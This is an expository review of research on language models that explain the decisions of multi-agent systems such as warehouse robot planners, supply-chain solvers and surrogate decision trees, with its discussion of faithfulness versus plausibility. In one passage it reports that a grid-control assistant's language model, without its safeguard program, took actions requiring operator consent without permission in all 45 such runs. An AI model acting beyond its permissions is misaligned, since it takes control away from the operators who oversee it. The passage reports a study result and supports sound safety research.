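# Language models as explainers of multi-agent systems: what is gained and what is not guaranteed

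## What does it mean for a language model to explain a multi-agent system?

A multi-agent system consists of several decision-making programs or robots that act in one environment and affect each other's results. Examples include the robots in a warehouse and self-driving cars on the same stretch of road. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard formal description. At each time step, every agent is in some local state, receives an observation of its surroundings and selects an action. The next state of the whole system has probability *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the states of all the agents at time *t* and *a*ₜ is all their actions together, so each agent's results depend on what the others do at the same time.

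In many of these systems, conventional algorithms make the decisions in a form that most people cannot read. Since 2023, researchers have been adding large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to explain to an operator or customer in ordinary language why the system did what it did.

### How the algorithms decide

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. Often it is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward, which computes a probability for each possible action. A search-based planner tries out sequences of moves and keeps one that avoids collisions or scores well. An optimisation solver takes a list of constraints and a quantity to maximise, and returns an assignment that satisfies the constraints and does well on that quantity. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent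 Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a school timetable. Alice would like to teach between 10 and 2 and cannot stay later, Bob cannot start before 9, and the scheduling algorithm gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4.

Real systems mix these methods. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a warehouse planner in which a neural network takes every robot's shortest path to its upcoming goals and outputs several candidate rankings of the robots. A planner scores the candidates, heavily penalizing any that leave a robot without a route, and keeps the best. It then routes the robots one at a time. The top-ranked robot plans around fixed obstacles only, and each later robot treats the routes of those ranked above it as moving obstacles. (Conflict-based search,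 an alternative, finds optimal plans by branching on each collision, but its computation time can grow exponentially with the number of robots.) If the best ranking leaves some robot without a route, a repair step goes through the robots in random order, checks each intended move for collisions and inserts waits where it finds them. The robots carry out the first few steps, and the cycle starts again.

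In simulated warehouses, the learned rankings raised throughput by 25% on average over random rankings. The system is still far from real-world deployment, according to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*.

Suppose robots 7 and 12 in such a warehouse reach a junction at the same time. Robot 7 stops, robot 12 passes, and an operator asks why robot 7 gave way. The most likely cause is that robot 12 ranked higher, so the planner had to fit robot 7's route around it. The ranking came from arithmetic on shortest paths, and the system contains no sentence that states a reason. The repair step may instead have inserted the wait, in which case a random order determined which robot waited.

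### Who decides and who explains

The operator asks an *explainer*, a language model that describes the decisions but does not make them. Removing it from the warehouse would not change any robot's path. In the driving experiments of Gyevnár and colleagues, for instance, a planner steers the vehicles by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations and favours the promising ones. The language model queries a simulator and writes up the results.

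A language model that explains a multi-agent system has access to the system's decisions only through its *evidence*, meaning whatever its designers supply about the system, such as logs, rules, simulation results or solver output. This differs from a chatbot justifying its own answer, where one program produces both the answer and the reason.

Its explanations are therefore *post-hoc*, meaning that something other than the process that made the decision produces them afterwards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had used the term somewhat more loosely, for anything people can learn from a model besides how it works. Lipton called how a model works its transparency, and noted that the division is not absolute.

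### From the system to the reader

The operator's understanding of the junction depends on three steps. Designers produce evidence about the system, the language model turns that evidence into text, and the operator reads the text and forms a belief about the system. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other two succeed.

The evidence always leaves something out. A warehouse log might list positions, ranks and waits without marking which waits the repair step inserted. Often the evidence comes from a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the agent's policy. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision tree, which reaches an action through a chain of yes-or-no tests. The paper describes the tree's rules as ones the agent "may have reasoned with", because the tree only approximates the agent. The tree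 can choose the same action as the agent by applying tests the agent did not use.

Language models also *hallucinate*, which means they make statements that are false or that their evidence does not support. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of a simulated rescue team in a follow-up paper, *Understanding Your Agent*. In the simulation, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. When the language model received a sample of the agent's past observations and actions instead of a path through the tree, about half of its explanations contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning.

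The model working from samples also erred toward behaviour that looks sensible. In some ambiguous test situations, an agent that explores every room first would make the same move as one that deals with rubble and victims on discovery. When the agent was in fact exploring, the model identified the strategy in none of 20 cases, against 90% with the tree path. An explainer in the warehouse could easily make the same mistake and write that robot 12 was carrying an urgent order. An operator would find that explanation natural, but the ranking network's input does not include urgency.

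The last step depends on the reader. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 people to compare explanations in pairs, and collected 1,106 answers. Hallucinations in the sample-based explanations did not significantly affect which explanation people found more helpful. The study does not show whether participants failed to notice the invented facts or did not mind them. Accurate text can also mislead. An operator who reads "robot 7 gave way because robot 12 had priority" may conclude that robot 12 always goes first, when the system draws up a new ranking every few steps.

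### True to the evidence and true to the system

A text can therefore match its evidence fully and still misdescribe the system. Suppose the warehouse's engineers train a decision tree on a month of logs, and the tree contains the rule that the robot from the more crowded aisle goes first. The rule is reasonable, since Zheng and colleagues found that their network tends to rank robots in congested areas higher. Robot 12 did come from the more crowded aisle, so the tree gives the right outcome, and the language model writes that robot 7 gave way for that reason, which agrees with the evidence. But this time the planner had found no route for one of the two robots, and the repair step, which processes robots in random order, happened to take robot 12 first. In another order, robot 12 could have waited instead.

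Comparing the text with the tree would never expose this mistake, but a *counterfactual* might. A counterfactual states what would have happened had some fact or action been different, for example that robot 7 would have crossed without stopping if robot 12's aisle had been empty. Someone with a simulator can check this by rerunning the junction with the aisle empty. The explainer of Gyevnár and colleagues collects its evidence this way, by having the simulator remove a vehicle or change a vehicle's behavior.

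A statement can also be true of the system and still count as a hallucination, because nothing in the evidence given to the explainer supports it. For example, an explainer that received only the two robots' positions might correctly write that a random order stopped robot 7.

### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

Language-processing researchers had already encountered a version of this problem with single models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. By analogy, an explanation of a robot system is faithful if it accurately reflects what determined the decision. In one of their examples, which resembles the warehouse arrangement, a separate component trained on human-written explanations generates text about a model's decision.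 They argue that such text will tend to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. When legal consequences depend on an explanation, they think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

Faithfulness is difficult to measure because nobody can observe a neural network's reasoning directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can change with the task and the model. Faithfulness is somewhat easier to check in a hybrid system like the warehouse planner, where an engineer can tell from the program whether the repair step inserted a given wait, but not why the network ranked robot 12 above robot 7. Summaries of an agent's general behaviour are also difficult to check. According to Admoni (2026) in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*,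 the more abstract and fluent the summary, the harder it is to assess whether it reflects what the agent actually does.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines *simulatability* as the degree to which explanations help a person or program predict a model's outputs. (Lipton used the word for a kind of transparency of the model as a whole.) *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a study of language models that explain their own answers, develops a counterfactual version. A person sees one input, the model's output and its explanation, then either infers what the model would do with a different input or reports that the explanation gives no basis for an inference. A good explanation should cover many unseen inputs and lead to correct inferences about them.

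In the warehouse, the operator would read about robots 7 and 12 and then predict which robot stops at the next junction. She might do well using the crowded-aisle rule, even though it had nothing to do with why robot 7 waited. Zhang and colleagues observed something similar when the language model itself made the predictions. One of their agents followed a fixed north-south route and ignored everything else. Given samples of this agent's behaviour, the model predicted its next move correctly in well over half the cases but never identified the reason for the move. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of usefulness can substitute for faithfulness.

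### Explanations before language models

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, enabled a robot to answer questions about its own controller, whether that was hand-written conditional logic or a network trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, which dealt with single agents, looks for the smallest logical formula that covers the states the question is about, then converts it into words using templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps to fill. Templates can only repeat the formula, so they leave little room for error in turning it into text, but they cannot correct a formula that describes the policy badly.

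*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) introduced free-form text, again for a single agent. People played the arcade game *Frogger* and explained each move aloud after making it. A neural network then learned to produce similar remarks for a game-playing program. Ehsan and colleagues called these remarks rationales and stated that they do not necessarily reveal how the program decides. They built two versions of the network. One received a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, which is about all an agent needs to play well, and the other received the whole board. The whole-board version gave more detailed rationales, and participants generally preferred detail. But if an agent plays from the window alone, such a rationale may cite cars and logs that did not affect its move.

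In the same year, Kraus and colleagues set out an agenda for explaining the decisions of systems that balance several people's preferences. In their ride-sharing example, a taxi drops Alice off before Bob, which annoys him. The system could tell him that her stop adds only 5 minutes to his trip, that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers, that sharing saves him $10, or that she teaches at 8. All of these may be true, but some reveal private information about Alice. Kraus and colleagues proposed generating a set of explanations and choosing the one most likely to satisfy the user, while taking fairness and privacy into account. They assumed that the system makes only true statements, but a true statement can satisfy the user without giving the actual reason for the decision. Their definition of a multi-agent environment was also narrower than the usual one. It excluded scheduling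 tasks on machines, because they considered only one agent to be really involved, and it might also exclude a centrally planned warehouse.

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) extended Hayes and Shah's method to teams with learned policies. Their program answers three kinds of questions: when agents do something, why they don't do it in a given state, and what they do under given conditions. It samples states by running the trained policy and reduces each one to yes-or-no features that the user specifies, such as whether a robot has detected a victim, so explanations leave out anything those features don't capture.

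The time needed to minimise the formula grows exponentially with the number of features and agents, so Boggess and colleagues added a filter that keeps only the ones relevant to the question. They still used templates to produce the sentences. For a simulated warehouse with 19 robots, the unfiltered method had not answered a "when" question after an hour, while the filtered one took under four seconds. In a study, 116 people answered questions about a rescue team, averaging 5.2 correct out of 6 with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones.

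Language models replaced the templates in 2023, when Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 paths from their surrogate tree. The 32 participants in their first study preferred GPT-4's explanations to template sentences built from the same paths. People could also ask follow-up questions, which earlier systems had handled only in fixed forms. When one user asked why the medic had ignored a victim in a nearby room, GPT-4 replied that either the observation had not captured the victim or the medic had not taken the victim into account. The path through the tree did not contain the information needed to tell which explanation was correct.

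## Why have a language model explain decisions that another algorithm makes?

Before language models, someone who wanted to know why a planning system had made a decision usually had to ask the people who built it. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at Microsoft, where an optimisation solver decides which servers go to which data centre and when. The employees who oversee its plans know the business but often not the mathematics, so they sent their questions to engineers. A few rounds of questions could delay a plan for days.

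Microsoft then connected the solver to GPT-4. An employee can now ask what it would cost to install a group of servers a week earlier. The language model turns the question into a small change to the solver's input, the solver runs again, and the language model reports the result. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report an accuracy of around 90% and estimate that employees save about 23% of the time they used to spend investigating such decisions. This case involves one solver rather than several agents, but the arrangement is the same as in the warehouse. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) had already described the idea of keeping the solver and running the language model alongside it.

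### The decision stays with an algorithm

The main argument for this arrangement is that the other algorithm can offer guarantees about its decisions. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) makes this argument for electricity grids, where solvers choose which power stations run and how much each one produces. A solver enforces the limits that engineers have written into the problem and can sometimes certify that no better schedule exists, while a language model that writes a schedule directly does neither.

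The warehouse planner offers less assurance, because nobody has proved that its neural network ranks the robots well. But the planner checks for collisions whatever ranking the network produces, and engineers can run the whole system through many simulated shifts before any real robot moves. If a language model misdescribes what happened at the junction, robots 7 and 12 still don't collide. The mistake directly affects only what the operator believes, though she may act on that belief, for instance by overriding the planner.

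Restricting a language model to communication takes extra engineering. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant around a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. The assistant answers operators' questions about the grid, so it doesn't strictly explain another algorithm's decisions, but it divides the work the same way. The language model chooses which approved analysis to run and writes the explanation. A separate program blocks unapproved tools, requires an operator's consent for any action with side effects, and copies every number in the answer directly from the calculation.

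These limits held in all 1,416 test runs, which covered four language models and included adversarial inputs. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the program, the same model went ahead without permission in all 45 runs that required permission, and calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. The program does not catch every error. The main model they tested chose the right tool 96.5% of the time, and a correct number from the wrong analysis can still mislead an operator.

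Other designs give the language model more influence. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a conventional controller proposes signal changes, and a language model explains them to operators and also recommends adjustments to the controller's settings. A filter checks the resulting actions for safety. Once someone adopts a recommendation, a full explanation of the controller's decisions has to include why the language model made it.

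### Questions in ordinary words

Proponents also argue that people without technical training can ask questions in their own words and then follow up. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets users do this with a single agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A user might ask why the agent doesn't behave more conservatively. The language model picks one of five kinds of explanation and fills in the settings, in this case by turning "conservative" into a number that makes the pumps respond more slowly. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 picked the right kind about 97% of the time, and the smallest model tested did so 85 to 89% of the time. Kim and colleagues generated the questions themselves, so the wording may be tidier than what operators would type.

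People who are new to a system may not know what to ask. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, connected a language model to a planner that works out which of a family's plans for an afternoon conflict. Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to formulate questions, so the researchers added buttons with suggested ones. In the main study, participants took 62% of their 1,679 questions from the buttons. Half of the conversations continued past the first question and answer, which is some evidence that people want to follow up.

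A language model can also misinterpret a free-form question when translating it for the algorithm. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. The user could see most of the failures, but then had to clarify the question. Errors are harder to notice when the question is ambiguous. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether a factory could be used "better", which might mean at lower cost or with higher output. The language model has to choose one meaning for the solver, and if it chooses the wrong one, the user gets a precise answer to a different question.

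### One record, several readers

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a language-model agent that words each explanation for its reader. Engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained the model, but the people who must act on the results, such as a road-safety manager or an energy trader, want to know why one variable matters more than another, or whether the data is reliable under all conditions. The paper compiles 112 questions that different readers might have.

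A language model can use one record to write for different readers, but they often need evidence that the record lacks. In the warehouse, the record of the junction might contain the two robots' ranks, their planned routes and a flag showing that the repair step inserted the wait. The operator wants to know whether to intervene, an engineer wants to know how often the repair step runs, and a customer whose parcel left late wants to know whether the wait caused the delay. This record doesn't cover how often the repair step runs, and it may not mention the parcel. The energy trader has the same problem if she asks how a prediction would change under some feasible intervention, because she can't learn that from a ranked list, however it is worded.

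With templates, someone has to write separate sentences for each reader and each type of question. A language model removes that work, but people have to prepare examples for it instead. Microsoft's system relies on a large collection of questions paired with the code that answers them, and Fouilhé and colleagues put worked examples in their prompts. A language model can also introduce errors in wording that templates guard against. In the afternoon-planning study, people with the language model scored about the same as people with templates, although they rated it as more helpful. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the language model summarised the planner's explanations correctly.

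### Letting the language model decide

A seemingly simpler alternative is to let the language model make the decisions and state its own reasons. *Pretrained LLMs as Real-Time Controllers for Robot Operated Serial Production Line* (2025) tries this in a simulated factory, where GPT-4 assigns two robots to four machines. A policy trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning outperformed GPT-4, averaging 89 finished parts in a simulated eight-hour day, but took about two days to train. The paper still favours the language model, partly because it can justify each choice in words. The paper includes an example justification but does not test whether the justifications are accurate.

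The prompt in that experiment contained hand-written conditions for when a robot may load a machine, and a fixed order of priority among the machines. The decisions are easy to explain largely because of these rules. An ordinary program could apply the same rules and print the one it used.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader critique of systems whose agents are language models. A language model can respond differently to the same situation, which gives engineers little control over procedures that must be safe or end in a particular state. Developers mostly train these models to answer users' requests, not to cooperate or compete with one another, and the models do poorly at inferring what other agents believe and intend. They also have trouble keeping a consistent picture of their environment. Their natural-language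 messages lack the precision of the structured languages that multi-agent researchers developed decades ago.

Some of this critique also applies to language models used as explainers. An operator who asks the same question about robot 7 twice may get two different answers, and a model that is bad at inferring intentions may be bad at describing them. The critique supports separating explanation from decision-making only because an explainer's mistakes do not directly move a robot.

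Some language models can now plan, although proponents of separation have often argued that they cannot, and Fouilhé and colleagues still cite evidence to that effect. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best of three conventional planners solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced by a random string. GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none of the original tasks. Results vary by domain. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 of 45 tasks, while that same conventional planner solved 31.

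Language models still cannot guarantee that a plan is valid. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a program that checks validity, and a factory could do the same, which would restore a good part of the safety argument. A checker cannot ensure that the language model finds a plan whenever one exists, or that the plan is the shortest. The language models also needed clusters of specialised chips and vastly more energy, whereas the conventional planners typically needed seconds on one processor core. That difference alone could rule out language models for a warehouse that replans every few steps.

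The planning scores support only limited conclusions. The competition tasks require one plan from a complete description, so they do not test La Malfa and colleagues' point about agents that must anticipate each other. Planning ability also may not carry over to problems with strict numerical limits. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) tested language models on running a power grid within its physical limits and concludes that operators should not yet treat the models' outputs as reliable decision support.

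*EvoSignal* (2026) takes an approach between these two, using a language model to write a traffic-signal control program that then runs the signals without the model. Engineers can read and test such a program, so they may need an explainer less, but a traffic operator who doesn't read code would still want one.

### Showing people the scores

The other alternative is to leave out the language model and show people the numbers that explanation methods produce. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) explains why these numbers can be hard to interpret. Before an operator opens a new light path through a fibre-optic network, a trained model predicts the path's error rate. A standard method called SHAP then scores how far each of the model's 12 inputs, such as the length of the path, pushed the prediction up or down. SHAP can also score the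 joint effect of every pair of inputs, which adds another 66 numbers. If the model rejects a route, an engineer must work out from these scores whether the rejection reflects a real problem or a mistake by the model.

Rezaei and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to turn the scores for 40 predictions into text. Two senior researchers rated the explanations without knowing which of two prompts had produced them. With the simpler prompt, which gave only the individual scores, they judged 96.3% of the explanations correct and rated their usefulness 3.77 out of 5. With a more structured prompt that included the pairs, the figures were 97.5% and 4.38.

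The difference in correctness was one rating out of 80, so the gain is mainly in usefulness. Raters judged correctness against the SHAP scores, not against the model that made the prediction. More importantly here, both groups of explanations were text, so the study did not compare text with charts. Its raters were specialists in explainable AI, who probably need the text least. The study also covered a single predictor, not a team of agents.

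The better prompt requires the language model to look for a reason in the pair scores and revise its conclusion when an input's effect contradicts what experts would expect. Sometimes the reason will be real. But an unexpected effect can also be a sign of a faulty predictor, so the language model could explain away an effect that an engineer would want to see.

Rewording raw scores cannot add information they lack. In *SPOTting the Future* (2026), a traffic operator must decide whether to follow or override a recommended change to the traffic lights. SHAP scores for a single moment miss critical signals that an explanation covering future steps reveals, and a language model given only those scores would miss them too.

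Sometimes, though, the numbers shown to operators are part of the decision. *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* (2026) describes a team of agents that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Their policy uses attention weights, which set how strongly each piece of information counts, and operators see the same weights. The paper calls these explanations faithful for that reason. The case for faithfulness is stronger here than for SHAP, and there is no text from a language model that could contain something invented. But the weights are only one part of the calculation, and operators have to work out for themselves what the weights mean.

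### The claimed benefits

*LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025), a survey, presents language models as a way to make AI decisions easier to understand and trust. It also describes explainable AI in general as helping developers find faults and helping companies satisfy regulators. Papers on individual systems tend to repeat some of these benefits, usually in the introduction.

Proponents should want *calibrated* trust, where people rely on a system only as much as it deserves, because more trust is not always better. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans from a conventional planner that was always right and from a language model that was right half the time. People trusted the conventional planner more, and explanations of the language model's plans did not significantly change how much they trusted the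 model.

| Claimed benefit | What would confirm it | What the sources offer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Readers of the explanations predict the system's decisions, or do better on tasks with it, than people without them | Fouilhé and colleagues measured task scores and found no significant gain over templates. Rezaei and colleagues collected usefulness ratings from two specialists. |
| Calibrated trust | People follow the system more often when it is right and override it more often when it is wrong | Chen and colleagues measured trust and acceptance of plans, but for a language model that made the plans. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* asserts a link between explanations and trust. |
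| Debugging | Engineers find deliberately planted faults more often, or faster, with the explanations | Bilal and colleagues assert it. Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate time saved on investigating decisions, which is related but doesn't show that anyone found more faults. |
| Compliance | An auditor, regulator or court accepts the explanations as fulfilling a specific duty | Bilal and colleagues assert it, with reference to European data-protection law. |

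The study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a test of calibration. Participants judged an average of 1.76 plans out of 2 correctly with explanations, compared with 1.52 without them. But the explanations included an explicit verdict on whether each plan was right, and participants read them before deciding. The improvement may show little more than that people believed what they read.

A simple, inexpensive experiment could test whether the explainer helps with debugging. Researchers could plant a fault in the warehouse's repair step, give half the engineers the explainer and time how long each group takes to find the fault. The test would also count convincing but wrong explanations against the explainer, because they would slow engineers down. An engineer who reads that robot 7 waited because of the crowded aisle, for example, would start by examining the ranking network instead of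 the repair step.

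## How can explanations be built from recorded behaviour?

The simplest method is to paste a record of what an agent did into a prompt and ask a language model to explain it. The prompt describes the environment and the task, lists recent steps (the state, the action and sometimes the reward) and ends with a question. This doesn't require training a model or inspecting the agent's code, so it works for any system that keeps a log.

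*Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much language models learn from such a list. The tests covered seven single-agent tasks, including driving a car up a hill and moving objects with a robotic arm, and three models: GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model received a stretch of the log and had to predict the next action or state, or work out one that the researchers had hidden.

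On the car task, which has three possible actions, the models did better than guessing. They did worse on tasks with larger sets of states and actions. A longer log generally helped at first, but the gains levelled off, and for the larger Llama model it could make action predictions worse. Numbering the steps improved results on most tasks, so part of the difficulty was reading the raw data.

Lu and colleagues also counted errors in the models' reasoning over 50 steps of the car task. GPT-3.5 misunderstood the task 9 times and left out needed information 9 times. The smaller Llama model misunderstood the task 30 times and made 25 mathematical mistakes. These models are several generations old. Current ones would probably make far fewer such errors, but they still couldn't find facts that were never recorded in the log.

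Such explanations are hard to check by reading them, as one result shows. The models had to judge whether a proposed next action was right. The smaller Llama model was correct 52% of the time when scored against what the agent actually did, but a human reviewer accepted only 40% of its answers. The agent sometimes acted illogically, and the reviewer then counted its actual action as wrong.

Engineers can add information from inside the agent to the log. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) adds a score for each input, computed from the agent's network, that estimates how strongly the input influenced the action. The paper tests this on two single-agent tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. With a plain prompt, the language models still made frequent reasoning errors.

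When larger models repeatedly criticised and rewrote their explanations, logical soundness rose by 23% on average and agreement with the input scores rose by 17%. Smaller models gained more from further training on good examples, with increases of 58% and 52% respectively. An explanation that agrees with the scores can still repeat any mistakes they contain.

### Imitating the agent with a decision tree

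The surrogate method from earlier sections puts a readable model between the log and the prompt. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests this method most fully. Its main example is the search-and-rescue team, which works in a building with 20 rooms in a grid. Rubble may hide a victim, so the engineer sometimes has to clear it before the medic can help. On each turn, an agent either moves to a neighbouring room or does its special job. Each agent sees only the room it is in, but the two share everything they find.

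The first step is to train a decision tree that picks the same actions as the agent. An obvious way is to record the agent at work and fit a tree to the recording, but small errors then build up. Suppose the tree sends the engineer into a room that the real agent would have avoided. The recording contains nothing about what to do from there, so the tree is likely to make another mistake, which leads somewhere even less familiar. An algorithm called DAgger deals with this by collecting data in rounds:

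1. Record the agent's states and actions, and train a tree to predict the action from the state.
2. Let the tree control the engineer, and record the states it gets into.
3. Find out what the real agent would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new tree on all of it, and repeat.

The method looks for the tree π̂ = argmin E[*L*(*s*, *a*, π)], where *s* is a state, *a* is the agent's action in that state, *L* is a penalty for the tree π choosing a different action, and the minimum is over all trees of the permitted kind.

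Zhang and colleagues say that their method needs only observed states and actions. The method does not require looking inside the agent, but its third step requires an agent that can still respond to new situations. A month of old warehouse logs would not be enough, because the engineers would have to run the planner again on arrangements of robots that the tree had produced.

In the second step, each time someone asks about a decision, a program feeds the current state through the tree and notes every test on the way from the root to the chosen action. The third step turns these tests into sentences using templates. In one example from the paper, the engineer moves east to room (1, 2), and the path contains 32 statements. Most are negative, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 3)". Only two identify rooms with rubble, (3, 4) and (2, 2).

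In the last step, the language model receives the path, the action, a description of the environment, a note on how to read the path, and three worked examples by a human expert. For the move east, the expert wrote that the engineer appears to be looking for rubble and may be heading for room (2, 2). The path doesn't state this goal, so the expert had to pick one of the two piles of rubble, ignore about 30 other statements and guess the goal. The language model has to do the same with every new path.

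Part of the prompt corrects errors the models would otherwise make about the game. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed north and south on this grid, and language models treated rubble as blocking movement, which it doesn't in this game. The prompt also includes a warning that the agent may not be acting optimally.

### When the model expects sensible behaviour

Scoring explanations requires knowing the real reason for each action, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' behaviour by hand. "Search" agents explore every room before doing anything else, "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else. However, these tests do not cover trained neural networks, which may be harder for a decision tree to imitate.

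The useful test cases are the ambiguous moves mentioned earlier, which an agent would make under either the Search or the Rescue strategy. In the paper's example, the engineer is in room (1, 0) and goes east. The two strategies would lead to different actions only on the next move, but their tree paths already differ. The Search path mostly checks which rooms are unexplored, while the Rescue path checks for rubble.

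GPT-4 wrote explanations from the tree path, a sample of the agent's past states and actions, or only the current state and action. A human expert scored them, and the table shows the share that named the agent's strategy correctly. Each figure covers 20 cases, 10 from the medic and 10 from the engineer.

| Agent's strategy and situation | Tree path | Sample of past behaviour | Current state and action only |
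|---|---|---|---|
| Search, goal several steps away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, goal reached with this action | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue, goal several steps away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal reached with this action | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |

The zeros occurred because GPT-4 had the information that the task was search and rescue and interpreted the agent's behaviour in ambiguous states as rescuing, even when given a sample of contrary behaviour. The results for the Fixed agents followed the same pattern. With the tree path, 80% of explanations correctly described the agent as following a set route, compared with 5% with the sample and none with the current state alone.

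The Rescue rows need careful reading for the same reason. In ambiguous states, GPT-4 correctly named the strategy 70% of the time without seeing any of the agent's past behaviour, because its default guess happened to be right. A test that uses only sensible agents will therefore make almost any explainer look good. For people who want explanations in order to find faults, the important cases are those where the agent does something unexpected.

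With only twenty cases, a score of 90% means 18 correct, which is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The gap between 18 correct and zero is much too large to be chance, but the gap between 70% and 75% for Rescue agents with distant goals means very little.

An agent's strategy is also easier to identify than its goal. For Search agents with a distant goal, the tree-path explanations identified the exact room in only 25% of cases. An operator would learn that the engineer was exploring but would usually be told the wrong destination.

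The expert then checked whether GPT-4 could use its own explanation to predict the agent's next action. With tree paths, it scored 80% to 95% in five of the six situations in the table. Human readers also predicted better with these explanations than without any. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 40% for Rescue agents whose current action completed their goal, compared with 75% using the sample of past behaviour. The path contains only the tests behind the current action, so if the engineer is clearing rubble, it rarely shows where the engineer will go afterwards. Accuracy was also 40% for Fixed agents, whose paths often showed that they had a set route but contained too little information to predict the next move. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the full current state to the prompt, but did not test this.

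A larger comparison also used GPT-4o, instead of people, to judge explanations. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, a small open model, each wrote explanations for the rescue team and two single-agent games, *Pacman* and the grid puzzle BabyAI. GPT-4o received the true facts and ranked the three versions of each explanation, so a method with no advantage would come first about a third of the time. When it ranked the rescue team explanations for correctness, the tree-path version came first in 50% of GPT-4's cases and 68% of Starling's.

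In *Pacman*, GPT-4's explanations from the current state alone were ranked most correct in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for those from the tree path. The paper's statement that tree paths ranked highest across all environments and models is therefore not quite right. Perhaps the model's assumptions are good enough in a familiar game with an obvious goal.

### How well does the surrogate copy the agent?

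An explanation from a surrogate depends on *surrogate fidelity*, the share of decisions for which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. Zhang and colleagues measured it over 5,000 simulated episodes. For Search agents, the tree matched the medic 87.7% of the time and the engineer 82.9%. For Rescue agents, the figures were 87.1% and 96.4%, and the trees always matched the Fixed agents. Fidelity was lower in the two games, at 77.9% for *Pacman* and 75.0% for BabyAI.

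When the tree and the agent disagree, the system gives no explanation. This is sensible, since the tree's path would lead to an action the agent did not take, but it leaves about one in six of the Search engineer's decisions and a quarter of those in BabyAI unexplained. These may well be the unusual decisions that people most want to ask about.

The filter also lets through cases where the tree and the agent agree by luck. When the warehouse's repair step chooses at random between robots 7 and 12, a tree will match the outcome about half the time, and the system would then present the tree's tests as the reason for the wait.

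Fidelity also falls when an explanation has to cover several agents. If the trees for the Search medic and engineer made errors independently, both would be right in about 73% of steps. Under the same assumption, if 19 robots each had a tree that was right 95% of the time, all the trees would be right in only 38% of steps. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

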